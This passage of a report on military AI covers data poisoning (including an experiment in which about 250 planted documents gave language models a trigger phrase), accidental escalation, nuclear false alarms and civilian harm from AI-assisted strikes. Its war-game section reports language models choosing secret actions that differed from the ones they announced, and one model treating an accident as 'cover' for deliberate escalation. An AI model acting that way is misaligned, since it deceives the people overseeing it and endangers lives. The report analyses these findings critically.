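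The turtle shows that the method can work on a real object, but not that it would work on a battlefield. An attacker there usually cannot edit the camera's picture and can only change what the camera sees, for example by painting a truck. The markings would have to keep working as the drone approached, through dust and shadow, and even if the drone's software had been retrained since they were designed. There is no publicly confirmed case of such markings causing a wrong strike in a war. Decoys and camouflage are cheaper and have already worked, so armies have less reason to try anything more elaborate.

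### Corrupted training data

An enemy might also tamper with software before anyone uses it. In data poisoning, an attacker adds misleading examples to the data used to train a program. This may make the program less accurate overall, or cause errors only when a particular trigger appears. A poisoned detector could recognise every tank in testing but later miss any tank with a certain mark on its roof.

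Poisoning has worked in experiments. In 2025 a team that included researchers from Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute planted documents in the training data of language models of several sizes. About 250 documents were enough to make even the largest model they tested produce gibberish whenever a chosen phrase appeared. The gibberish was harmless, and the experiment did not show that similar poisoning would change a targeting recommendation.

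There is no public proof that an enemy has poisoned the training data of a military targeting program, but an army can do some of the same damage itself by labelling decoys as real targets. When Maven's contractors retrained its software overnight on pictures of Russian tanks, they had to label objects that the enemy had put there. If 10% of the objects labelled as tanks in such pictures are decoys, the software will learn to recognise decoys as tanks, and a test that uses pictures with the same wrong labels will score those mistakes as correct.

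### Attacks on industry

Factories and chemical plants face hackers as well. In 2017, attackers used malicious software that investigators named Triton to break into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These controllers shut equipment down if the pressure or temperature becomes dangerous. The attack was discovered after some controllers detected a fault and shut down part of the plant. Nobody was hurt, but disabling the controllers could have removed the last protection against an explosion or a toxic leak.

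At its worst, an attack of that kind could kill more people than a stray drone. The gas leak at the Bhopal chemical plant killed thousands, while the drone that exploded in an apartment building in Galati injured two people. A large fleet of hijacked weapons could do far more harm than one drone, but nobody has faced that yet.

Deliberate interference is more common in war than in industry. Most plants will never face anything like Triton, but a long-range drone flying towards a defended port is likely to meet interference on every flight. Weapons also lack an easy way to stop safely. The Saudi controllers shut equipment down when something went wrong, but a drone in flight has to come down somewhere, and at least three of the four that came down in Finland still had their explosives on board. A hijacker can also fly a drone to a target of their choice, which isn't possible with a plant.

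### Defences and their limits

Armed forces can make navigation harder to disrupt. Encrypted satellite signals are much harder to imitate than open ones, though a strong jammer can still drown them out. A drone can also navigate by matching the ground below to stored pictures, as the recovered Russian drones did. This needs no outside signal, but it works poorly in cloud, when snow has covered the landmarks, or over open water such as the Gulf of Finland.

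Some safety rules fail when navigation fails. A drone programmed to disarm itself outside a permitted area cannot reliably do so if it miscalculates its position. A timer that disarms the explosives after the planned flight time would not depend on position, but the drone could still hit something in another country before the time ran out.

Using several kinds of sensor makes deception harder. A wooden launcher may look real in an ordinary camera image but too cold in an infrared one. Suppose a drone has two sensors, each of which mistakes 10% of decoys for real launchers and misses 10% of real ones, and their errors are independent. If the drone attacks only when both sensors identify a target as real, it attacks 1% of the decoys (10% × 10%) but misses 19% of the real launchers (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). A commander who cannot accept so many misses may let either sensor trigger an attack, but then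 the drone attacks 19% of the decoys. An enemy can also fool both sensors at once by putting a heater inside the decoy, and then their errors are no longer independent.

Signing software protects against tampering. The manufacturer uses a secret key to attach a digital signature to each program, and the weapon will not run a program whose signature does not match, so code changed by an intruder is blocked. But the signature shows only who approved the program, not that it is safe. A program that has a flaw or was trained on poisoned data can still have a valid signature. An enemy who steals the key can sign software that will run on every weapon that uses that key.

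Eckersley recommended in 2018 that, until researchers understood these attacks better, armed forces should not use machine learning where an adversary could influence its inputs. That would mostly allow its use in logistics and equipment repair but rule it out for finding targets, because the enemy decides what much of the battlefield looks like. The recommendation is hard to follow for a force whose drones are being jammed, since recognition software is one of the few ways to guide them without a radio link. Ukraine and Russia have both turned to it for that reason, and each now depends more on cameras that the other side can try to deceive.

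## Exchanges between automated systems and unintended escalation

When a weapon hits the wrong target, the other side may mistake the accident for a deliberate attack and retaliate, causing more deaths after the weapon has stopped firing. Strategists call this accidental escalation. A factory robot that injures a worker doesn't create this risk, because there is no adversary to retaliate.

### How an accident becomes an exchange of fire

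Suppose two rival navies, A and B, patrol the same strait during a crisis, and both have automatic air defences.

1. A's software mistakes one of B's patrol aircraft for an incoming missile.
2. A's ship shoots the aircraft down, either automatically or because a hurried crew accepts the software's label.
3. B's radar records a missile launch and the loss of the aircraft.
4. B's ship fires back.
5. A's radar records B's missile. A's crew may now believe that their software was right all along.

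Rechecking the data at step 3 would not help B much, because B's radar is working and A really did fire. The data show that A fired but not why, so a careful analyst would only become more certain that A attacked.

The American F-16 pilot who fired at a Patriot battery in Iraq in 2003 was in B's position, because the battery's radar really had locked onto the jet, but that exchange ended after one shot.

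The table shows who could stop the escalation between the two navies. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had about a minute to decide. The other times in the table are rough illustrations.

| Stage | Who could break the chain | Time if people decide | Time if the response is automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's software mislabels the aircraft | A's operator, by checking another radar or calling the pilot | About a minute | A few seconds |
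| A's missile is flying | A's operator, if the missile has a self-destruct command | Under a minute | Under a minute |
| B detects the launch | B's local commander, by holding fire and asking A what happened | Minutes | A few seconds |
| B considers retaliating | Leaders on both sides, by talking | Hours or days | None, because B's ship has already fired |

Most of the time available for thinking comes just before B retaliates, so automating the retaliation removes far more of that time than automating the first shot does.

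Whether the fighting grows also depends on how each side's reply compares with the attack it answers:

*size of the nth reply = size of the first attack × r^n*

Here *r* is the size of each reply divided by the size of the attack before it. Suppose the first attack uses ten missiles and replies come every 30 seconds. If *r* is 1.5, the tenth reply, five minutes later, would use 577 missiles, though both sides would probably run out first. If *r* is 0.8, the tenth reply would use only one. Programmers could keep *r* below 1 in their own side's weapons, but not in the enemy's.

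Even a system that works perfectly can escalate a crisis, because leaders may change their minds after they have programmed it. Scharre (2019), in *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, gives an example from the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. American leaders decided in advance that they would attack if Soviet forces shot down a reconnaissance plane over Cuba. They held back when a plane was shot down, but an automated system programmed with the original decision would have attacked.

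There is no known case of two automated weapon systems escalating a fight by themselves. Scharre calls such an escalation a "flash war", after the 2010 "flash crash" in the US stock market.

### The flash crash of May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share indexes were already down about 4% when they fell another 5% or 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. The official inquiry, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (CFTC and SEC, 2010), traced the fall to one large sale in a nervous market. At 2:32 p.m. an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index and were together worth about $4.1 billion. The firm was trying to protect an investment, not to manipulate the market, according to a New York Times report quoted by Drum (2010).

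The program sold at a rate that depended on how many contracts had changed hands in the previous minute, regardless of price. Many of the buyers were high-frequency traders, whose computers can buy and sell within a fraction of a second. They quickly resold the contracts, often to each other. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. According to the inquiry's summary, reprinted in the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010), these traders exchanged about 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, while their combined holdings barely changed.

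At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Buyers came back and prices steadied. The firm's program kept selling until 2:51, while prices were rising, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The pause had stopped the fall without anyone fixing the program or switching it off.

In a separate problem with individual shares, many trading firms stopped offering to buy when safety limits in their own software took effect. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that some shares then sold for less than a penny and others for as much as $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 of the most extreme trades.

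The crash is good evidence that programs can together cause harm even when each does roughly what its owner wanted. Two air defence systems could likewise pass every test separately and still escalate when they interact. The safety limits have a military parallel. An air force may scatter its bombers to protect them from a surprise attack, and the other side may think the air force is preparing to launch one.

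But the exchange could stop all buyers and sellers at once, whereas in war, Scharre writes, "there are no referees to call time out". A navy that pauses alone may lose a ship if the attack turns out to be real. Nobody can cancel a missile strike afterwards, either. Low prices also attract buyers, which helps slow a market crash, while deaths tend to escalate a conflict. Scharre warns that an accident that kills enemy troops could inflame public opinion and make it hard for leaders to back down.

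Scharre concludes that states will have to build circuit breakers into their forces. In financial markets, circuit breakers limit crashes but do not prevent them, and more than 1,200 tripped on one day in 2015. A military version might let a battery fire four missiles before a person has to authorise more. That would limit the damage from a false alarm, but an enemy who learned the limit could exceed it by sending five missiles.

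### False alarms of nuclear attack

Nuclear early warning is the best-documented case of people having only minutes to decide whether to believe a machine's report of an attack.

On 9 November 1979, screens at the American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Data from a test scenario had got into the live warning system. Fighter jets took off. Officers contacted the radar and satellite stations directly and learned that the stations had detected no missiles.

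On 3 June 1980, a faulty computer chip worth less than a dollar made American displays show rapidly changing numbers of incoming missiles. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers noticed that screens at different command posts did not match, and the sensors had detected no missiles.

On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five American missiles after picking up sunlight reflecting off clouds. Scharre recounts that the system's alert to its operators was "missile launch". The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, judged that the system was malfunctioning. He later explained that a real American first strike would have involved far more than five missiles.

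The American officers could consult other sensors, but Petrov had to decide before ground radars could confirm or rule out an attack, relying on little more than his knowledge of how a nuclear war would probably start.

In peacetime, an officer who doubts an alarm is usually right, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose a warning system never misses an attack and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, only about 1% of alarms are real. If a crisis raises that chance to 1 in 100, about 91% are real. The system is no more accurate, but an officer now has good reason to believe it. A false alarm is therefore most dangerous when relations are bad, as they were during the false alarm of September 1983, less than four weeks after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner.

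These three alarms cannot show how often human restraint would fail, though they are often cited as proof that people are a reliable safeguard. Payne (2026) notes in *AI Arms and Influence* that everyone who studies nuclear crises faces "survivorship bias", because every crisis on record ended without nuclear use. Even without this bias, three cases are too few to estimate the failure rate well. If officers wrongly believed 63% of such alarms, there would still be a 5% chance of getting through three in a row safely (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37). By the same 5% standard, thirty safe outcomes in a row would lower the upper limit on the error rate from 63% to about 10%. Many other false alarms have occurred, but staff dismissed most of them so easily that they reveal little about the hard cases.

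Future officers may also find it harder to be sceptical. Scharre worries that they will overtrust AI warning systems because they cannot see how the software reached its conclusion. An officer can check an alarm against the readings from a radar station, but may have no separate readings to check if software has already merged those from every station into one probability.

### Language models in simulated crises

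Researchers have used war games to study how AI behaves in a crisis. In 2024, Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and their co-authors had language models act as the leaders of imaginary countries. Some games began peacefully, others with an invasion or a cyberattack. The researchers told the models that their actions would have real-world consequences, and another model described those consequences after each simulated day. The models that played the leaders, all now long out of date, included early versions of ChatGPT and Claude. According to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), they readily escalated and sometimes used nuclear weapons.

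Payne, a professor at King's College London, tested three newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In each game, the two players led opposing fictional nuclear powers. Each turn, they announced an intended action and then secretly chose an actual one, which could be different. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

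At least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of an all-out nuclear attack. Three games ended in all-out nuclear war. The models differed in how far they went:

| Model | Games in which it used battlefield nuclear weapons | Games in which it threatened all-out attack | Games in which it reached all-out war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
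| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. Opponents backed down after only 25% of nuclear-level actions, which include threats.

GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the storyline.

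Payne also built accidents into the game. Each nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of becoming a more severe one, and only the player responsible learned that it was unintended. This resembles the situation of the two navies. Some players tried to exploit their own accidents. Claude, for example, reasoned that one might provide "cover" for a deliberate escalation.

*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticises this feature. The accidents could only make an action more severe, and they caused two of the three all-out wars. In both, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action, so the 14% in the table reflects random accidents as well as the model's choices. Payne reports the same facts but still counts GPT-5.2 among the models "willing" to escalate to all-out war. His finding that 86% of games had an accident also follows largely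 from the rules. With a 10% risk per action, a game with 20 nuclear-level actions has an 88% chance of at least one accident.

The scoring is another weakness, because the side that took the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and enough territory won the game. The models could see the results of earlier turns, so they could have learned that escalation helped them win. People playing by these rules might also use nuclear weapons freely, since nobody dies, but Payne had no human players for comparison. He cites an earlier experiment in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts, but it used older models and a different scenario.

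*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) argues that war games played by language models provide data about the models, not about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. It suggests that the models escalate partly because of their training data. Published writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. Officials are more doubtful in private, but those conversations rarely end up in the training data.

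Payne accepts that the scenarios are artificial and that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. His results cannot show how a real command would act, because its officers can object, its allies can call and its leaders may be afraid. The results are more relevant to how language models advise commanders. Those in Maven already help staff draft courses of action, and a model that never suggests a concession could narrow the options a rushed commander considers. Kahn and colleagues found that West Point cadets were fairly good at resisting wrong advice when identifying aircraft, but did not test them on decisions about whether to retaliate.

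### Reasons to expect restraint

Many accidents between states have not led to war. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile that came down more than 100 kilometres inside Pakistan. Both countries have nuclear weapons. Pakistan protested but did not retaliate. Estonia, Finland and Romania did not treat the stray drones of 2026 as attacks either.

An accident does not always lead to retaliation, even when the victims believe it was deliberate. Iranian leaders accused the United States of shooting down Iran Air Flight 655 on purpose. Less than three weeks later, they accepted a ceasefire in their war with Iraq. Some historians think the shootdown contributed to that decision by convincing Iran's leaders that the United States was about to join the war against them.

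This record is strong evidence that a single accident rarely starts a war, but much weaker evidence about automated exchanges, because leaders in all these cases had hours or days to decide what to do. The incident in Pakistan also involved only one missile, which killed nobody. A fault that sent 50 missiles would have been much harder to explain as an accident.

Automation could also make a crisis safer. Scharre points out that if AI gave reliable warning of a surprise attack, states would have less reason to attempt one. If software correctly identified aircraft in seconds, commanders would have more of their few minutes left to decide what to do.

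Surprise attacks are too rare to provide enough data to train an AI system to predict them. In the 1980s the Soviet Union ran an intelligence programme called RYaN, which looked for signs that the United States was preparing a nuclear attack, such as the amount of blood in blood banks. Nobody had examples of real nuclear attacks to test these signs against, and an AI system would have the same problem today. AI is more likely to help with common tasks, such as telling an airliner from a fighter, because engineers can check its answers.

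The LessWrong essay suggests using AI only in a system that could veto an escalation but never start one. An error would then cause a delay instead of an attack. A government that feared a real first strike might still refuse to accept that delay.

### Hotlines and incident agreements

During the Cuban Missile Crisis, one of the Soviet leader's messages took nearly 12 hours to reach Washington in readable form. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line the next year. In 1971 they also agreed to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects, or if an accident risked a nuclear explosion. A 1972 agreement on incidents at sea barred their navies from simulating attacks on each other's ships and set rules for manoeuvring at close quarters.

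Scharre and Michael Horowitz proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in 2021. It could, for example, set a distance that drone boats must keep from foreign warships. Such a rule would be easy to program, but each side would have to trust that the other had programmed it.

A hotline is too slow to stop an exchange that takes seconds. It can help only if something else creates a pause, such as a limit on how many missiles a ship may fire without new orders. The government that calls must also persuade the other side that the attack was an accident, which is difficult because a government that had attacked on purpose would make the same claim. Grounding the weapons involved would be more convincing, because the government would lose the use of them.

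Governments do not always use their hotlines. India took two days to publicly acknowledge its stray missile, and Pakistan complained that India had not called at once. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

The United States and China have discussed an emergency channel for AI since 2023. Formal talks in Switzerland in 2024 went badly. The Chinese delegation treated American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). That November, the two countries still agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

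In September 2026, after a summit in the United States, the US and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely, but neither defines what counts as an incident.

Experts interviewed for *US, China plan AI incident channel*, by the American broadcaster VOA, mostly expected the planned US-China channel for AI incidents to cover civilian systems. The consultant Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country might be one trigger. He says both governments would first have to require their AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution says that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. The channel might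 not cover a drone boat that fired on a Chinese ship by mistake.

Progress has been slow. US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue had begun and that the two countries were setting up the channel, according to the Russian state media report *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (Sputnik, 2026). On 12 November, *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (EconoTimes, 2026) still described the channel as "proposed". The governments had promised another round of talks that month, but neither report confirms that it took place.

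## Whether AI assistance has made strikes more accurate

Targeting software that makes mistakes may still make strikes more accurate if people working without it make more mistakes. The strike on the school at Minab cannot show whether it does, because one accident does not give an error rate for targeting with or without the software.

### What a fair comparison would need

The most useful measure of accuracy is the share of strikes that hit someone or something the commander did not mean to hit. An investigator would compare this share for strikes planned with and without AI, in the same war, under the same rules and against similar targets. Armed forces have published almost no such data.

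Comparing strikes made with and without AI assistance can give the wrong answer if the comparison ignores the type of target. For example, if software halved the error rate in both open country and towns, but commanders used it mostly in towns, where mistakes are more common, strikes made with it could still have a higher overall error rate than strikes made without it.

| | With software | Without software |
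|---|---|---|
| Error rate in open country | 1% | 2% |
| Error rate in towns | 5% | 10% |
| Strikes in open country, of 1,000 | 200 | 800 |
| Strikes in towns, of 1,000 | 800 | 200 |
| Wrong strikes in total | 42 | 36 |

Someone who saw only the totals would conclude that the software had made strikes less accurate.

The investigator also needs a large sample. If 10% of strikes go wrong without software and 5% with it, the investigator needs about 435 strikes of each kind for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Few campaigns have that many of both kinds, and in those that do, how each strike was planned is usually secret. The attacker and local residents often disagree about whether the dead were civilians.

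### How often people get it wrong

On 29 August 2021, American forces followed a white Toyota around Kabul for about eight hours, believing its driver was preparing a bomb attack. A drone then fired a missile at the car, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation and had been loading containers of water. The Pentagon defended the strike at first and admitted the mistake nearly three weeks later, after journalists had traced Ahmadi's movements.

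The Air Force's inspector general partly blamed confirmation bias, saying the people watching the car had interpreted what they saw to fit what they already believed. *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* (2025), a law journal article, cites the inspector's finding that a lack of high-resolution video also played a role. The video did show a child about two minutes before the launch. Software might have spotted the child, as Maven's software spotted the shepherd in an earlier test, but no detector could have told from that video what was in the containers.

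The Kabul strike might have stayed on record as a success if journalists had not investigated it. Official figures therefore give only a minimum for how often people make such mistakes.

CNA, a research organisation that has long analysed operations for the US military, has studied the causes more systematically. CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* draws on more than 2,000 incidents over 20 years and finds that each involved at least one of 12 "pathways to harm". Misidentification is only part of the problem. *Mistakes in War* (2024), a legal study, discusses five kinds of targeting mistake in American counterterrorism strikes:

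- misidentifying the target
- failing to detect civilians nearby
- setting off secondary explosions
- hitting civilians who enter the area after the weapon is released
- misjudging beforehand whether the expected harm to civilians is proportionate

Recognition software can help mainly with the first two. How much it could reduce the death toll by preventing misidentification depends on how many deaths misidentification causes:

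*fall in civilian deaths per strike = share of deaths due to misidentification × share of those deaths that the software prevents*

More strikes can cancel out an improvement in accuracy. In a hypothetical case where misidentification causes half of civilian deaths and software prevents half of those, civilian deaths per strike fall by a quarter. A force that then carries out a third more strikes will kill as many civilians as before (0.75 × 1.33 ≈ 1).

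An overhead camera also cannot see civilians inside a building, and a better detector would not change that. Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism, a network of journalists, examined 884 air operations by the United States and its coalitions between 2007 and May 2025. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia*, a summary of that investigation, reports that attacks at night caused the largest share of civilian casualties. A suspect may be easier to find at home at night, but the suspect's family is often there too. Wes Bryant, the former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, said that failures to identify civilians in these conditions contributed to many of the deaths.

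### The case that AI reduces harm

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, argued in the late 2000s that robots could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot does not get tired, frightened or angry, and it can hold its fire when a soldier would shoot in self-defence. It can also combine information from more sensors in less time than a soldier can. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", a program that would check each attack against coded rules, such as a ban on attacking hospitals, and block any attack that broke them.

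Most of Arkin's evidence is about human failings. He cited a 2006 US Army survey in which about one in ten soldiers and marines in Iraq reported having mistreated civilians, and mentioned the crew of the USS Vincennes. The survey mainly concerns deliberate misconduct, so it reveals little about accidents. The Vincennes is better evidence that stress distorts judgment. But Arkin's only evidence that a machine would do better came from simulations. A rule against attacking schools would not have protected the school at Minab, because the database listed it as a military building.

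Larry Lewis, who has studied civilian casualties and friendly fire at CNA for more than 20 years, bases a similar argument on real operations. His 2018 report *Redefining Human Control* criticises the belief that human control over "the trigger pull" is a cure for the risks of autonomy. Digital Watch's *The human-machine relationship* summarises a talk in which he said that wider human involvement may do more good than a human decision at the last moment, and that autonomous systems could reduce both friendly fire and civilian casualties.

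*Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) describes a pilot who received information about a threat and wrongly linked it to a place where there were civilians and friendly forces. The pilot attacked that place and caused casualties among both groups. A program could compare the threat's reported location with the weapon's aim point and warn the pilot if they did not match.

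Lewis also wants software to look for indirect harm. CNA (2018) gives the example of a coalition strike on a bridge over the Euphrates in 2017. The strike killed no civilians, but the bridge carried a main water pipe, so destroying it cut off Raqqa's water supply. Machine learning could speed up the study of how people use an area and might have revealed the danger in time.

Lewis's evidence is stronger than Arkin's because he shows where people have failed and suggests a specific check for each failure. But he does not measure how many of these errors a program would catch in a war, or how many false warnings it would give pilots and planners. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, an advocacy group, also thinks AI could help armed forces improve their record, though she wants humans to remain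 accountable.

Jack Shanahan, the first head of Project Maven, told Albergotti that finding the right balance between humans and machines would be crucial in future training, and warned of "short-circuiting critical human review". He did not claim in either remark that Maven has saved civilians.

Albergotti himself makes the bolder argument, comparing military AI with self-driving cars, which he says have far fewer fatal accidents than human drivers. The comparison is useful mainly for showing what data is missing in war. Researchers can count self-driving cars' miles and crashes and compare them with those of human drivers on the same roads, but armed forces publish no equivalent figures for strikes. Albergotti also concedes that automation could make more strikes possible and so "make deadly errors at scale".

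A test by Vals AI, a research institute, bears directly on his claim that AI would probably have avoided the mistake at Minab. The institute showed leading AI models satellite pictures of the site from 2024 and 2025, one with children visible on a playground, and asked the models to mark or rank military targets. According to Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*, an Albanian news report, Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a military target in 69% of ordinary runs. Results varied considerably between companies' models.

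This is a reason not to assume that any capable model will recognize a school. But the models were general-purpose, and asking them for military targets may have made them more likely to report some. A program designed to look for schools could also search maps and websites. Analysts would have to answer the same question about the same pictures before we could judge whether the models did worse than people would.

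### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

The closest thing to a public comparison from a real war covers Somalia, where Maven's recognition software arrived in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for the casualty monitor Airwars, compared the two years before that date with the two years after. The Intercept published the study as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's summary of the Intercept article, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). The deaths per strike and the last column are calculated from those figures.

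| | Two years before | Two years after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Civilians killed per strike, at least | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | About 1.4 times |

Most of the rise in civilian deaths corresponds to the rise in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. About 35 of the 54 additional deaths therefore correspond to the larger number of strikes, and about 19 to the higher number of deaths per strike.

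Only the toll per strike is relevant to accuracy, and its rise could be due to chance. The proportions in the last row imply that about 9 of the 64 earlier strikes harmed civilians, as did at least 31 of the 153 later ones. If the underlying risk had not changed, a gap of about this size would still appear roughly a quarter of the time.

A bigger weakness is that the rules for strikes changed in the same period. In March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of "active hostilities". American forces had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. During most of the Obama presidency, they could attack suspected members of the armed group al-Shabab only if they judged them a threat to the United States. The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia* reports that the new directive let American forces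 kill anyone they judged to be a member of al-Shabab. *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* (Oladipo, 2026) reports that the change also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes.

Looser rules would probably increase both the number of strikes and the civilian deaths per strike, with or without AI. They took effect about nine months before Maven arrived, so the period before Maven includes strikes under both strict and loose rules. A better comparison would use only the strikes between March and December 2017 as the "before" period, though this would leave even fewer strikes to count.

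It is also unclear how much the Americans used Maven in Somalia. According to Manson, analysts there soon stopped using the early software. The Pentagon has not disclosed which strikes Maven assisted. If it assisted only a few, it can explain little of the change in either direction.

How monitors count deaths also affects the result. Airwars collects local reports and grades the evidence for each incident. For example, Airwars (2018) lists a reported drone strike at El Adde that injured three to five civilians. It classes the strike as a single-source claim and the civilian harm as "contested", because claims about who was responsible conflicted. If local journalists covered strikes more thoroughly after 2017, the recorded harm per strike could have risen without any change in the real figure.

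The official count of civilian deaths is far lower. By February 2020, US Africa Command had accepted only two in more than a decade of operations in Somalia, a woman and a child killed in April 2018. The Intercept (2020) reported Airwars' view that the true number might be as much as 6,800% higher, or nearly 140. The command accepts a death only if the evidence shows that American forces were more likely than not responsible. UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link Jamaame civilian deaths to US strikes* describes a 2025 case in which the command confirmed that it had carried out strikes in an area but did not accept reports that they had killed 10 to 12 civilians there. Going by the official figures, strikes in Somalia would seem to have harmed almost no civilians either before or after Maven arrived.

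Whether deaths per operation rose or fell can depend on the years chosen, and a longer period reverses the trend. According to Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths*, Airwars counted 67 strikes and ground operations under Trump's two predecessors in an earlier report, with 59 to 157 alleged civilian deaths. It counted 276 in his first term, with at least 134 to 174 deaths. Using the lower numbers, deaths per operation fell from 0.88 to 0.49. This does not show that Maven made strikes safer, because the counts include ground raids and older, poorly documented incidents.

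Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role from a large sample of cases. The study concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm. This is a fair response to people who claim it did, but the same figures are too weak to show that Maven increased harm.

### The vehicle at Barisha

The software's role is clearer in the October 2019 raid by American special forces on the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound. According to Shabibi, who draws on Manson's book, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it.

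A farm labourer named Barakat later told the American broadcaster NPR that two friends had been driving him home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm. It opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results.

The software detected a real vehicle. If Barakat's account is true, the mistake was to treat the vehicle as a threat, and the public record does not show whether the software, an analyst or the commander made that mistake. A standard test of the software would have scored the detection as correct and the human observers' failure to see the vehicle as an error, although that failure would probably have spared the three men.

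Better detection can therefore increase accidental deaths if decisions about what to attack do not improve too. At Barisha, the commander had to judge a newly discovered vehicle about 300 metres from an ongoing raid, probably with little time to find out who was in it.

### Strikes with no record of whether AI was used

On the night of 2 February 2024 the United States attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in retaliation for the drone attack on Tower 22. One strike hit a parked car in the Iraqi town of al-Qaim and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. Later that month Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that Maven had helped identify targets for the 2 February strikes. The military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi by mistake and sent his family a letter of condolence.

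Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), part of a joint investigation with The Independent, asked whether AI had contributed to the strike. Central Command first said there was "no indication" that anyone had used AI in targeting it. It then said it had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was one of the 85 Moore had described. The second answer weakens the first, because finding no indication of AI use is little evidence against it if nobody kept a record.

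Central Command also said it had found no errors in the analysts' vetting or in the estimate of harm to bystanders, according to The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026). If the car was the intended target, al-Rawi's death may not have resulted from misidentification. Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, told the newspaper that the statement implies the military cannot trace the information that led to a strike. In The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026), she says that a state has a responsibility to know whether it used AI in any of its strikes.

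Internal investigations have not established whether AI assistance has made strikes more accurate. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and says that none examined the technology used to select the target.

Poor records make good software and bad software look alike. Suppose half of all strikes use AI, and records wrongly describe a share *w* of the strikes in each group. Then:

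*recorded difference in error rates = true difference × (1 − 2w)*

If the true error rates are 5% with AI and 10% without it, and 30% of the records in each group are wrong about whether AI was used, the recorded rates will be 6.5% and 8.5%. The difference shrinks from 5 percentage points to 2, and an investigator would need about 2,700 strikes of each kind, instead of 435, to detect it. If half the records are wrong, the recorded rates will be the same.

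That calculation assumes the mistakes in the records are random. If officers look for AI involvement only after an accident, the software will seem more dangerous than it is. If they leave AI out of accident reports to avoid embarrassment, it will seem safer than it is.

Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said in 2025 that his agency used AI so routinely that it had created a standard label for AI-generated intelligence products. The label would help investigators only if it stayed with the information through to the strike record.

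### Iran, Gaza and Ukraine

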